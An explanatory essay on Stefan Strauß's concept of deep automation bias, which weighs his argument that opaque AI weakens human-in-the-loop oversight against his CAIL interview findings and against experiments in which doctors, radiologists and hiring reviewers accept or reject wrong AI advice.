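# Strauß's deep automation bias objection to human-in-the-loop oversight of AI

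## Strauß's argument that opaque AI weakens human control

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a particular medical diagnosis, and they often keep a "human in the loop" as a safeguard. This person reviews the system's output, or can intervene, before or while it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes the work as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and stepping in where necessary. In medicine the arrangement also expresses an ethical commitment that, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the clinician should keep both the authority to decide and the accountability for the decision.

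Human-in-the-loop oversight works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad output and has the means to stop it. Stefan Strauß, a researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment, argues that AI makes both less likely. People already tend to accept computer output unchecked. AI that is complex, opaque and unpredictable strengthens this tendency, and a person nominally in control may have little actual control. Strauß calls this deep automation bias.

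In *Deep Automation Bias* (2021), his main paper on the subject, Strauß calls human-in-the-loop concepts "basically essential" and asks for better ones. The paper does not mention the EU's AI Act, so anyone who uses its argument against legal oversight duties is applying it to a question Strauß did not address there.

### Automation bias before AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Much of the early research comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly test scenarios and traced the bias to a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's signals instead of carefully gathering and weighing information themselves. A pilot with this bias relies on an alarm, or the absence of one, instead of checking the instruments.

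Two kinds of error follow, and both occurred in an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Six times, the aid failed to announce an event that needed a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, and a student who did nothing made an omission error. Six other times, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made a commission error. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although the aid improved their performance overall.

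This set-up was not opaque. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages, and the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. So automation bias can occur without AI, even when a system is easy to check, and Strauß's claim is about what AI adds to it.

### What AI adds, according to Strauß

Strauß introduced deep automation bias in *From Big Data to Deep Learning* (2018), where he describes two sides of the problem. One is people's trust in machines. His example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Although the technique was simple, some psychologists considered using the program for therapy. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's unconscious assumption that a computer behaves as a human would, and Strauß considers this effect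 one source of unfounded trust in AI.

Deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of an artificial neural network, learns which features matter from the data instead of having programmers specify them. This makes it opaque, so users, and sometimes experts, have difficulty finding out how the system reached its output. Strauß contrasts this with purely rule-based software, which may also confuse users but whose behavior an expert can predict and verify. With self-learning systems, he argues, the expert may understand no more than anyone else. He quotes Joel Dudley, an engineer who built deep learning models for healthcare: "we don't know how they work".

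Strauß argues that the opacity of AI and people's tendency to trust it too much make each other worse. People who cannot find out how a machine works are tempted to trust that it works well. They often have no time to do anything else, because the system computes faster than they can interpret its output. Strauß does not expect better interfaces to solve this, since a product can be pleasant to use and still be beyond its user's control. He adds that when an automated system behaves consistently over time, designers can learn where people trust it too much and adjust the design, but that this is harder when the system keeps modifying itself.

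### Why technical fixes do not satisfy him

By 2021 a large research community was working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and much of its effort went into tools that detect and reduce bias in data. Strauß considers these tools useful but insufficient. He objects partly to the terminology. Definitions of fairness contradict each other, and "transparency" can mean, to a software designer, hiding details so that they don't overwhelm users, which is nearly the opposite of what a user needs to understand the system.

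Strauß's more substantial complaint concerns emergent bias, a concept taken from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work. This bias arises only when people use a system in a setting that does not suit it. An algorithm that allocates resources well in the hospital it was designed for may mislead the staff of a small rural clinic. Cleaning the original data would not reveal the problem, because it comes from the mismatch between the system and the clinic.

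He also warns that a system that automatically corrects its own bias becomes harder to follow, because a reviewer may understand neither the bias nor the correction. This holds for corrections that run continuously during operation, but applies much less when a developer corrects a model once, documents the change and tests the result before release.

Strauß describes this whole set of problems as a "wicked problem", a term that Horst Rittel and Webber developed in 1973 for questions of planning and public policy. Such a problem has no definitive formulation and no final test of a solution, and each one is a symptom of some larger problem. This explains why Strauß expects that fixing one biased feature of an AI system would leave the larger problem in place. He concedes that the ten properties on Rittel and Webber's list were not made for software development and may matter less to engineers.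 One of these properties, that a wicked problem allows no trial and error, is in tension with the regular reviews he proposes, which depend on people being able to find and correct mistakes.

### The two circles

The 2021 paper centres on a diagram of two overlapping circles. One circle represents the system's behaviour and contains technical factors, which are the quality of the data and the model, usability, and how transparent the system is to someone who wants to examine it. The other represents the user's practice and contains human factors, which are skills, resources (mainly time and knowledge) and practical experience, and awareness that there might be a problem. Each factor is paired with one at the same level of the other circle. Usability, for example, is paired with user skills, since a badly designed screen does more harm to a novice than to an expert.

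Strauß's diagram shows uncertainty in the overlap. A poor model makes the output uncertain, and an inexperienced user under time pressure cannot tell how uncertain it is. Strauß derives two risks from this. The first, at the top of the diagram, is over-reliance, the danger of automation bias, in which a person follows output that is wrong. The second, at the bottom, is limited controllability and a loss of agency, in which the person cannot intervene effectively, whatever they think of the output. These risks interact because someone with few ways to examine a system has little basis for intervening, and will not look for one if they are unaware of any problem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make the same connection in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warning that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

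Strauß concludes from the diagram that the risk of deep automation bias rises with the mismatch between system behaviour and user practice. In this account, the AI system, like any computer program, contains a simplified model of reality, while the user has a richer one. The simplification is harmless as long as the system stays predictable and the user can intervene. Problems arise when the two models diverge and nobody notices. The input may be wrong, or correct but incomprehensible to the user. An invalid output may go uncorrected. The system may also run exactly as designed and still produce a result that is inappropriate in the setting, such as a violation of privacy.

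Strauß argues that the process reinforces itself over time. People expect too much of a system and act on its unpredictable output. Their decisions become less reliable, and they come under pressure to adapt to the system's behaviour. They tolerate its failures because they have no better option, and alternatives become scarcer as more of society depends on AI. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a narrower version of this cycle, in which a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and loses the judgement that comes from drafting them. Strauß's cycle also involves institutions, and would continue even if every reviewer kept their skills, because an organisation that has dismantled the old procedure cannot easily return to it.

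### An autopilot and a bookshelf

Strauß compares a conventional aircraft autopilot with an imagined replacement that uses deep learning. The conventional autopilot usually follows fixed rules and needs only a plausible model of the aircraft's surroundings, not a full picture of the world. The pilot can compare that model with the instruments and take over when something looks wrong. Pilots can still rely on the autopilot too much, but training and good design reduce the danger. The replacement continuously optimises the route and gives the pilot no effective way to intervene. The pilot lags behind it, each correction conflicts with a new decision by the autopilot, and the conflict escalates. Even a perfect explanation of the autopilot's behaviour would not help a pilot who could not act on it.

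That last remark is the best part of the example, but it also exposes a weakness. The imagined autopilot keeps changing and has no working override. Strauß simply stipulates the missing override, which causes much of the danger. Rule-based software can create a similar problem. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, conventional flight-control software with no machine learning, that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little information about it and inadequate training, and the EDPS recounts that in emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it. The system contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. These pilots had come to distrust MCAS, so their problem was a lack of control rather than blind faith. This shows that the risk at the bottom of Strauß's diagram can arise without the one at the top.

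Strauß's second case is hiring software that scored job applicants' qualifications from video and gave better scores to people who sat in front of a bookshelf. He writes that deep automation bias occurs if a recruiter uncritically accepts the software's preselection, whether from ignorance or indifference. Applicants without a bookshelf are then less likely to get an interview, and the recruiter may never learn why.

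Strauß's summary of the software is slightly inaccurate. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested the software, a product of the German start-up Retorio. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that it rated personality and gave no qualification score. It rated a test subject as much more conscientious and less neurotic when he had a bookshelf or a picture behind him than when he had a plain background. An employer would still have to decide how such ratings bear on fitness for a job. A recruiter could object at that step, though few are likely to if the ratings look scientific. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, add that people who expect an algorithm to be less biased than a human may be more likely to overlook its bias.

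The details of the test support Strauß's argument about debiasing. He argues that a developer could make the software ignore the background, but every other questionable criterion would remain. The journalists found that glasses made one woman appear less conscientious, a headscarf made her appear much less neurotic, and darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her rating for agreeableness.

However, they found all this without understanding how the software worked, by changing one thing at a time and comparing the scores. Someone with time, access and a method can therefore examine an opaque system. The recruiter has none of these when looking at a single applicant, who appears only once and in front of only one background. Opacity in Strauß's sense depends on the reviewer's situation as well as on how the system works, which is clearer from his examples than from his general statements.

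### Weak points in the concept

*Deep Automation Bias* contains no measurements. Strauß gives no scale for the mismatch between system and user, so two assessors could disagree about whether the mismatch is large for the same hiring software, and the paper gives them no way to settle it. The rule that risk grows with mismatch is also partly true by definition, because Strauß elsewhere says that deep automation bias occurs when system behaviour and the user's interpretation of it diverge. In the German abstract of a companion article, he introduces the role of such discrepancies as an assumption. He calls his model a draft and a heuristic, and it is a reasonable list of places to look for problems, but it cannot show that AI makes people less vigilant than older automation did, or by how much.

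The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Strauß writes at length about whether a system is accountable, but says little about whether reviewers have to answer for wrong decisions, which would presumably affect how carefully they check.

The word "bias" also fits some of Strauß's cases poorly. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow an automated cue without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the cue anyway. Both forms assume that the evidence is there. In Strauß's worst cases, it is missing or nobody in the reviewer's position could obtain it. A recruiter who accepts a score because there is no way to check it has not obviously reasoned badly, and being told to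 be more vigilant would not help. Deep automation bias thus covers both a habit of mind and a lack of means to check, and an employer who wants to address it needs to know which of the two is the cause.

Strauß writes that supervised learning typically involves less automation than unsupervised, reinforcement or deep learning, with deep learning currently at the top. But these categories overlap. Supervised learning means training on examples labelled with the right answer, while deep learning refers to the kind of model being trained. Developers often combine the methods, so one model can fall under nearly every rank on Strauß's scale. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, describe how large language models, which are deep networks, first learn to predict text without human labels, then usually go through supervised fine-tuning, and finally learn from human feedback,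 often by reinforcement learning.

Strauß's hiring example does not fit the ranking either. The Rennes School of Business lists Retorio among the tools whose makers train the algorithm by matching interview data with human analysis, which is supervised learning. *AVI-Personality* (2026) describes how datasets for this kind of work still include personality ratings from human annotators. The ranking mixes up how a system learned with how much of a decision it takes over. An employer could let a simple supervised model reject applicants automatically, or use a deep network only to suggest interview questions.

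The most serious objection to this argument is that many deployed models do not keep learning in use. Strauß asks how anyone can scrutinise a system that "dynamically changes its algorithmic rule sets", and much of his contrast with older automation depends on such systems. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job* that developers build AI agents on models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed at deployment and rarely change afterwards. Retraining costs money, can destroy earlier abilities and requires a new round of safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that test reports and external approvals refer to one specific set of weights, so a model that kept learning would lose its certification. A reviewer's experience with a fixed model therefore stays useful until the next update.

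The objection also has limits. Tablan and colleagues, whose company develops memory systems for AI agents, changed an agent's behaviour without changing its model by keeping the weights frozen and adding an external store of lessons from past tasks. On a test of customer service in banking, the agent's success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the only feedback was whether each task had succeeded. Research on models that alter their own weights is also advancing. Downes (2026) reports in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* on a November 2026 paper in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a language model a damaged version of itself and had it repair the fault. If such methods reach ordinary products, Strauß's description will fit more systems than it did in 2021.

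His argument also applies to systems that do not keep learning, because they too can be opaque and unpredictable. A frozen neural network still relies on patterns that nobody wrote down, and a reviewer who has seen it handle a hundred cases may not foresee how an irrelevant detail will change the result in the next one. How far this weakens human control depends on what researchers call verification complexity, meaning how much effort and knowledge it takes to check whether an output is correct. A pilot can compare a proposed route with the terrain and the fuel supply without knowing how the software found it, but a recruiter who receives a score for conscientiousness would have to interview the applicant to check it, which is work the employer bought the software to avoid.

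## Strauß's remedies and his interview evidence

Strauß proposes to counter deep automation bias with more and better organised human review. The review model in his 2021 paper requires a human in the loop, by which he means not only people who label data or correct a model during training, but also people who examine the system while it is in use. These reviewers need not be developers, but they should understand how the system works and what it does where the organisation uses it. He also treats automation as a choice that needs a justification, so an organisation without good reasons to automate can decline to do so.

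### Four checks on a rejected applicant

Reviewers in this model check a system for explicability, validity, plausibility and acceptability. They apply each check to the system's input, its output and the action that follows, and go on to the next check only if no significant doubt remains. Strauß does not apply the model to an example, but hiring software suits it well. If a program scores a video interview and the employer's system automatically rejects the applicant for a low score, the video is the input, the score is the output and the rejection is the action.

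Explicability means that people can understand the system's behaviour. A reviewer would ask what the program measured in the video and how this led to the score. If the vendor supplies only a number, that already raises significant doubt, and Strauß would have various experts examine the system more closely. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the review of almost any deep neural network at the first question. Strauß softens it by asking only for as much explanation as suits the setting, but he doesn't say how much explanation a rejected applicant is owed.

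If the explanation is good enough, the reviewer checks validity, meaning that the system operates correctly and its information is accurate. The reviewer would confirm that the program scored the right person's video, the recording was intact and the employer had set the intended pass mark. Someone with access to the records can do most of this without understanding the neural network.

A formally correct score may still make no sense, so the next check is plausibility. Strauß wants people to be able to follow the result without doubting how it arose or whether the system would produce it again. The reviewer could watch the interview, read the applicant's CV and ask whether anyone who knows the job would rate this person so low. They could also have the system score the same interview with a different background behind the applicant, much as the Bavarian journalists did. If adding a bookshelf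 raises the score, the experts have to examine the program.

Acceptability concerns whether the result suits the setting, including legally and ethically. A score could be reproducible, and even predict performance at work, but still be lower for people with a speech impediment. The employer would also have to consider whether a program should reject anyone before a person has read the application. While a legal or ethical question like this is open, Strauß wants the organisation to stop using the system, so the employer would have to go back to reading applications.

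This is the strictest rule in the model, and Strauß applies it narrowly. Doubts about explicability, validity or plausibility lead to expert review, but he does not require the system to stop in the meantime. A program whose scores nobody can explain could therefore keep rejecting applicants while the experts deliberate. He also doesn't say what the employer owes to applicants it has already rejected.

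For the in-depth review, Strauß proposes a board of people with technical, organisational, legal and ethical skills, or a mix of developers, planners, decision-makers and practitioners. The board would examine the whole system, including its design and its results in different settings. For example, it could compare the scores of hundreds of applicants.

### Reviewers who may share the bias

The main difficulty with the model is that it relies on reviewers' doubts to reveal a problem, and people with automation bias fail to doubt. A recruiter who trusts the program will find the score understandable, valid, plausible and acceptable. Strauß writes that if reviewers answer all the questions positively, there was no observable risk of deep automation bias. But reviewers would give the same four answers whether the system was sound or they were inattentive.

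The model contains three partial answers to this problem. One is that, ideally, more than one person should take part in the review. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of faulty scores. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same faulty score only 9 percent of the time. If seeing the score sways them both, that figure could stay close to 30 percent. An employer could make shared mistakes less likely by having one reviewer rate the applicant before seeing the score, but Strauß does not ask for this.

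Strauß also wants reviewers who know the setting. At the rural clinic in his earlier example, a nurse might notice that a staffing plan makes no sense there, even if the software's developer would not. But this works only when an error looks odd to someone with experience, and a preference for bookshelves doesn't show in a single application.

Strauß's best answer is to hold frequent in-depth reviews that do not depend on anyone reporting or suspecting a problem. A board that tests the program on altered videos can find a fault that every recruiter has missed. However, he does not say how frequent the reviews should be, who appoints the board, or whether it can overrule management. If developers and decision-makers sit on it, some members will be judging their own work. A board also finds patterns, usually after the fact, so the proposal is more convincing as a way to audit a system than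 as a way to catch individual errors, such as the wrongful rejection of one applicant.

### Twelve interviews

Strauß's *Don't let me be misunderstood*, a December 2021 article in the technology assessment journal TATuP, presented a framework of indicators for detecting deep automation bias. He wanted the framework to strengthen critical AI literacy, his term for the ability to judge what an AI system can and cannot do in a given task.

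He then studied the subject in workplaces. The research project CAIL, named after critical AI literacy, examined how AI changes knowledge work. The Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, funded it. The project's web page at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), *Technology competence for the constructive use of AI-based technology in companies*, dates it from January 2023 to June 2024 and announces case studies and interviews. The final report, Strauß's *CAIL* (2024), came out in November 2024 and gives October 2024 as the project's end date.

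The project team interviewed twelve experts between June 2023 and March 2024, using a prepared guide. The interviewees worked in fields such as journalism, IT, finance, medicine, education and employee representation, and the report identifies them only by the letters a to l. The team also discussed interim results in two workshops with labour experts and works councillors, who represent a company's staff. Strauß does not explain how he chose the twelve or analysed their answers, and he does not include the questions. The report's overviews of medicine, the media, education and office work take the place of detailed case studies and rely largely on published literature.

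Strauß devotes one sentence to misjudged AI output, writing that the interviewees confirmed, each in their own area, that people misjudge AI-generated results. He cites all twelve interviewees but quotes none of them and describes no incident. His German word for misjudgements, *Fehleinschätzungen*, would also cover algorithm aversion, the opposite error, in which people reject correct machine advice. So it isn't certain that all twelve were talking about over-reliance.

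The interviews still have some value as evidence. People in such different jobs recognise the problem that automation bias is evidently not confined to cockpits and flight simulators. But twelve interviewees chosen in an unknown way cannot show how common it is. Nor can the interviews show that opacity causes it, because Strauß did not compare opaque systems with transparent ones, and an overworked clerk may approve results from both without checking them. The project had also assumed before the interviews that AI increases risks such as deep automation bias.

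Strauß cites ten interviews for the claim that users often lack the knowledge and critical awareness to judge whether an AI system is useful. He cites nine for the claim that companies feel strong pressure to react to the market, and he thinks this pressure leads many of them to introduce AI without a clear purpose. If he is right, many reviewers start work before anyone has decided what counts as a good result.

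### Expert tools and AI used in passing

The report's most useful idea is the contrast between AI as an expert tool and AI that people use in passing. In medicine, staff typically use a system for a defined task, such as marking a suspicious area on a lung X-ray. They know what an error could do to a patient, approval rules are strict, and the decision stays with the doctor. Strauß sees something similar in journalism and research, where professional standards require people to check facts. He expects less benefit and more trouble in general office work and education, where people often try a chatbot on whatever comes up, with no agreed purpose or standard of quality.

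Strauß attributes the difference mainly to expertise, responsibility and a clear task. How hard the output is to verify probably matters too. He notes that people can check an AI-generated image by looking at it but have to proofread a text, which takes much longer. A radiologist who sees a marked area can look at the same spot on the scan, while a journalist with a summary of forty documents has no similarly quick check, however strong the professional ethic. Strauß also cites work on skin cancer by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), who found that faulty AI output can mislead even medical experts.

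AI used in passing also creates a problem that the 2021 model does not address. Software companies add AI functions to operating systems and office programs that a business already uses, and sometimes the business cannot switch them off. Because the business never decided to introduce an AI system, it has not appointed reviewers for these functions.

A deliberate introduction can also go wrong. Austria's public employment service launched the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot built on ChatGPT. It soon became clear that the chatbot gave women and men different career recommendations and reproduced gender stereotypes. Strauß considers this an example of the mismatch between a system's behaviour and its use, and he thinks the developers could have prevented many of the problems.

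### Critical AI literacy as a remedy

Strauß deliberately adds the word "critical" to "AI literacy". He argues that common definitions of AI literacy describe the skills people need to use AI effectively and responsibly, and so assume they will use it. He wants people without technical training to be able to decide against using AI. They should know roughly how a system works and where its limits are, and be able to interpret a result and check whether it is correct and plausible. They should also know whether to correct a doubtful result, discard it or ask for a closer examination of the system.

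The framework in the report places the four checks from 2021 between a technical level and an ethical one. The technical questions are where the data come from, whether outside systems supply more, and how the model learned. The ethical questions are whether using the system is lawful, legitimate and necessary. Strauß recommends repeating the assessment for several uses of the same system. He is also more cautious than in 2021 about a clean result, noting that a system that passes may still make errors. But when he explains the framework, he asks for a closer analysis of any doubt and does not repeat the demand to take the system out of operation.

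Strauß intends the framework partly for works councils, which could bring in reviewers with less reason to defend the software than the managers who bought it. Under Austrian law, employers must tell the works council about automated processing of employees' personal data and let it inspect the basis for the processing. But labour experts told Strauß that employers often overlook this duty and works councils have to insist on it.

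The report does not test whether people who learn the framework catch more errors, and literacy alone could not give a reviewer everything they need. A trained recruiter might distrust a score but lack the time to check it or the authority to ignore it. Strauß is aware of this. He calls time a very underestimated resource and wants every workflow to leave the final decision with a person. He also writes that human-in-the-loop concepts work only as well as working conditions and people's competence allow. He objects to arrangements in which people merely assist the AI.

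Strauß has since continued this work. ÖAW lists several talks in April and May 2025, including one in Linz on approaches to critical AI literacy and one in Graz on what such literacy means for the future of knowledge work.

### Does the argument need weak AI?

In the 2024 report, Strauß describes generative AI as a small office helper that nobody should expect to be reliable, and considers AI suitable for routine tasks but hardly for complex ones. He writes that it can produce pieces of software but not complete, usable applications. This assessment is out of date by late 2026. AI agents build working software and often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Strauß also says that AI can never generate new knowledge, but this follows from a definition of knowledge that requires experience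 and reflection, so it is of little use to a company judging what AI can do.

Some of his advice depends on the low estimate. He warns companies that AI will at first create more work than it saves, because people have to find and correct so many errors. That warning is less persuasive if errors are rarer. His argument about deep automation bias depends much less on the estimate, because a system can be complex, opaque and unpredictable and still be very good at its job. If it is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer has little reason to suspect the hundredth result, which may be a long analysis that takes days to check. Mathematical proofs that a computer can verify are one exception, because nobody has to understand how the AI found them.

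Better AI is a bigger problem for Strauß's remedy. Critical AI literacy depends on people without technical training being able to judge whether a result is correct and plausible. That is a reasonable expectation for the minutes of a meeting they attended, but much less so for an analysis they could not have produced themselves. Companies can now ask AI for far more work of that second kind than when Strauß held his interviews.

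## Experiments and field data on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Strauß's objection includes three testable claims: that people who review AI output accept many of its errors, that opacity makes this worse, and that training and warnings do not fully prevent it. His twelve interviews could not settle any of them. Experiments are better suited because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. So far, the claim about opacity has the least experimental support.

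### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and the reviewer accepts 30 of those 50 along with all 950 correct results. Over-reliance is then 60 percent, although the reviewer agrees with the AI in 980 cases. A second reviewer who overrides 20 cases at random agrees with the AI just as often, but on average catches one error and rejects 19 correct results. An employer would have to know which outputs were wrong to tell these two reviewers apart.

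A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without it, so researchers need a comparison. They can give another group correct advice or no advice, or ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

Strauß's argument draws on research that largely predates current AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, point out that earlier reviews by Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017) dealt with traditional computer aids. Goddard and colleagues found that people tend to rely too heavily on these aids less often when they have experience and confidence in their own judgement, and more often when they face a high workload or time pressure. Lyell and Coiera found that more complex verification makes people more likely to trust automation when they shouldn't.

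### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The review notes that the AI was simulated, so these figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

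*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting them was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of each group did so.

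Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received flawed advice in half of their cases. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1 percent. The second group's averages understate the effect of the errors because they include the cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice.

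Wrong advice can do this kind of harm even when an AI system helps overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they usually kept their answer (64.6 percent of cases) but gave it up about a third of the time.

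*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much better result from a trial comparing pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Being able to examine the tissue may have helped the pathologists catch errors, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because radiologists can examine mammograms too.

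Together, these studies support Strauß's claim that reviewers, including those with years of professional experience, accept wrong output, but the studies do not establish a single figure for how often this happens.

### Explanations and opacity

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people reject wrong AI output, as they should if opacity makes people accept it. In the study, 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right in 75 percent of cases, and some of them also saw an explanation in plain language. Participants overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw explanations did follow correct advice more often (74.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent), which made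 them more accurate overall.

Another kind of openness, showing people the separate assessments behind the system's advice, made them worse at catching errors. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, the system assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its technical specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants who saw both caught 25.0 percent of the errors, compared with 37.5 percent among those who saw only the final advice. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but participants apparently took it as confirmation.

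The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. Others received a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify errors.

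Their figures for wrong diagnoses support a narrower conclusion, that step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list but no better than a bare diagnosis at stopping errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 25 to 31 percent with little or no explanation, and 63 to 80 percent with the list. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75 percent when it gave a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

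Other studies have found similar effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and notes that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians who had been right kept their answer against wrong AI advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's cited sources supported it. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These groups were small and not randomly assigned, so physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously.

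*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested ways for an AI assistant to help people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. The assistant searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence. Raters relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and level of confidence. When they saw only the search results and selected quotations, the assistant helped them when it was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. This held for the sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where unaided people were more accurate than the AI. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the assistance that steered them more strongly made them less accurate.

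These results count against the simple idea that people accept wrong output because nobody has explained it to them. They do not refute Strauß's claim about opacity, because a system can give an explanation and remain opaque, as when a language model writes a fluent justification that does not show how it reached its answer. The results also expose a risk in Strauß's four checks. The first is whether people can understand the system's behaviour, and a convincing explanation could lead a reviewer to answer yes and approve an error.

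Verification complexity, meaning how hard an answer is to check, fits the results better than opacity does. A quotation from a reliable source lets a rater check the AI's sentence, while an account of the AI's reasoning mostly encourages the rater to agree. Strauß's argument would be stronger if it said that people over-rely on AI when they cannot check its answers, whether because of opacity or for some other reason.

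### Training and warnings

The trial in Pakistan shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) provides weak evidence that familiarity helps. Among participants whose first choice was right, wrong AI advice misled 32.3 percent of those with prior experience of AI and 40.2 percent of those without. The evidence is weak because the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

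*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested warnings in a hiring experiment. The 93 participants, most of them students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated another. One group received a warning that such systems make errors. A second group learned that data protection law made them responsible for checking the assessment and that they would have to justify their choices. A control group received only basic instructions.

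The warning led people to check more. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. But they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job. All groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. Participants who checked more did tend to choose better, so the extra checking might have improved their choices in a harder task.

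Reminding people of their responsibility made them feel more responsible but did not make them check more. This counts against the idea that naming a responsible person will make oversight effective. It also conflicts with a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people who were responsible for the quality of their decisions checked the automation more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment expect someone to judge them, so the reminder may have added little.

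Experiencing a system's failures may reduce overreliance more than hearing about them. *Check the box!* cites earlier studies of process control in which people who saw the automation fail during training later relied on it less. However, in The Parliament Magazine article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Strauß is therefore right that training and warnings do not fully solve the problem, but some kinds of training may reduce it considerably.

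### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion complicates Strauß's account, because reviewers who trust AI too little also make mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment in this section, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 hiring or lending decisions in a row, choosing between two applicants each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

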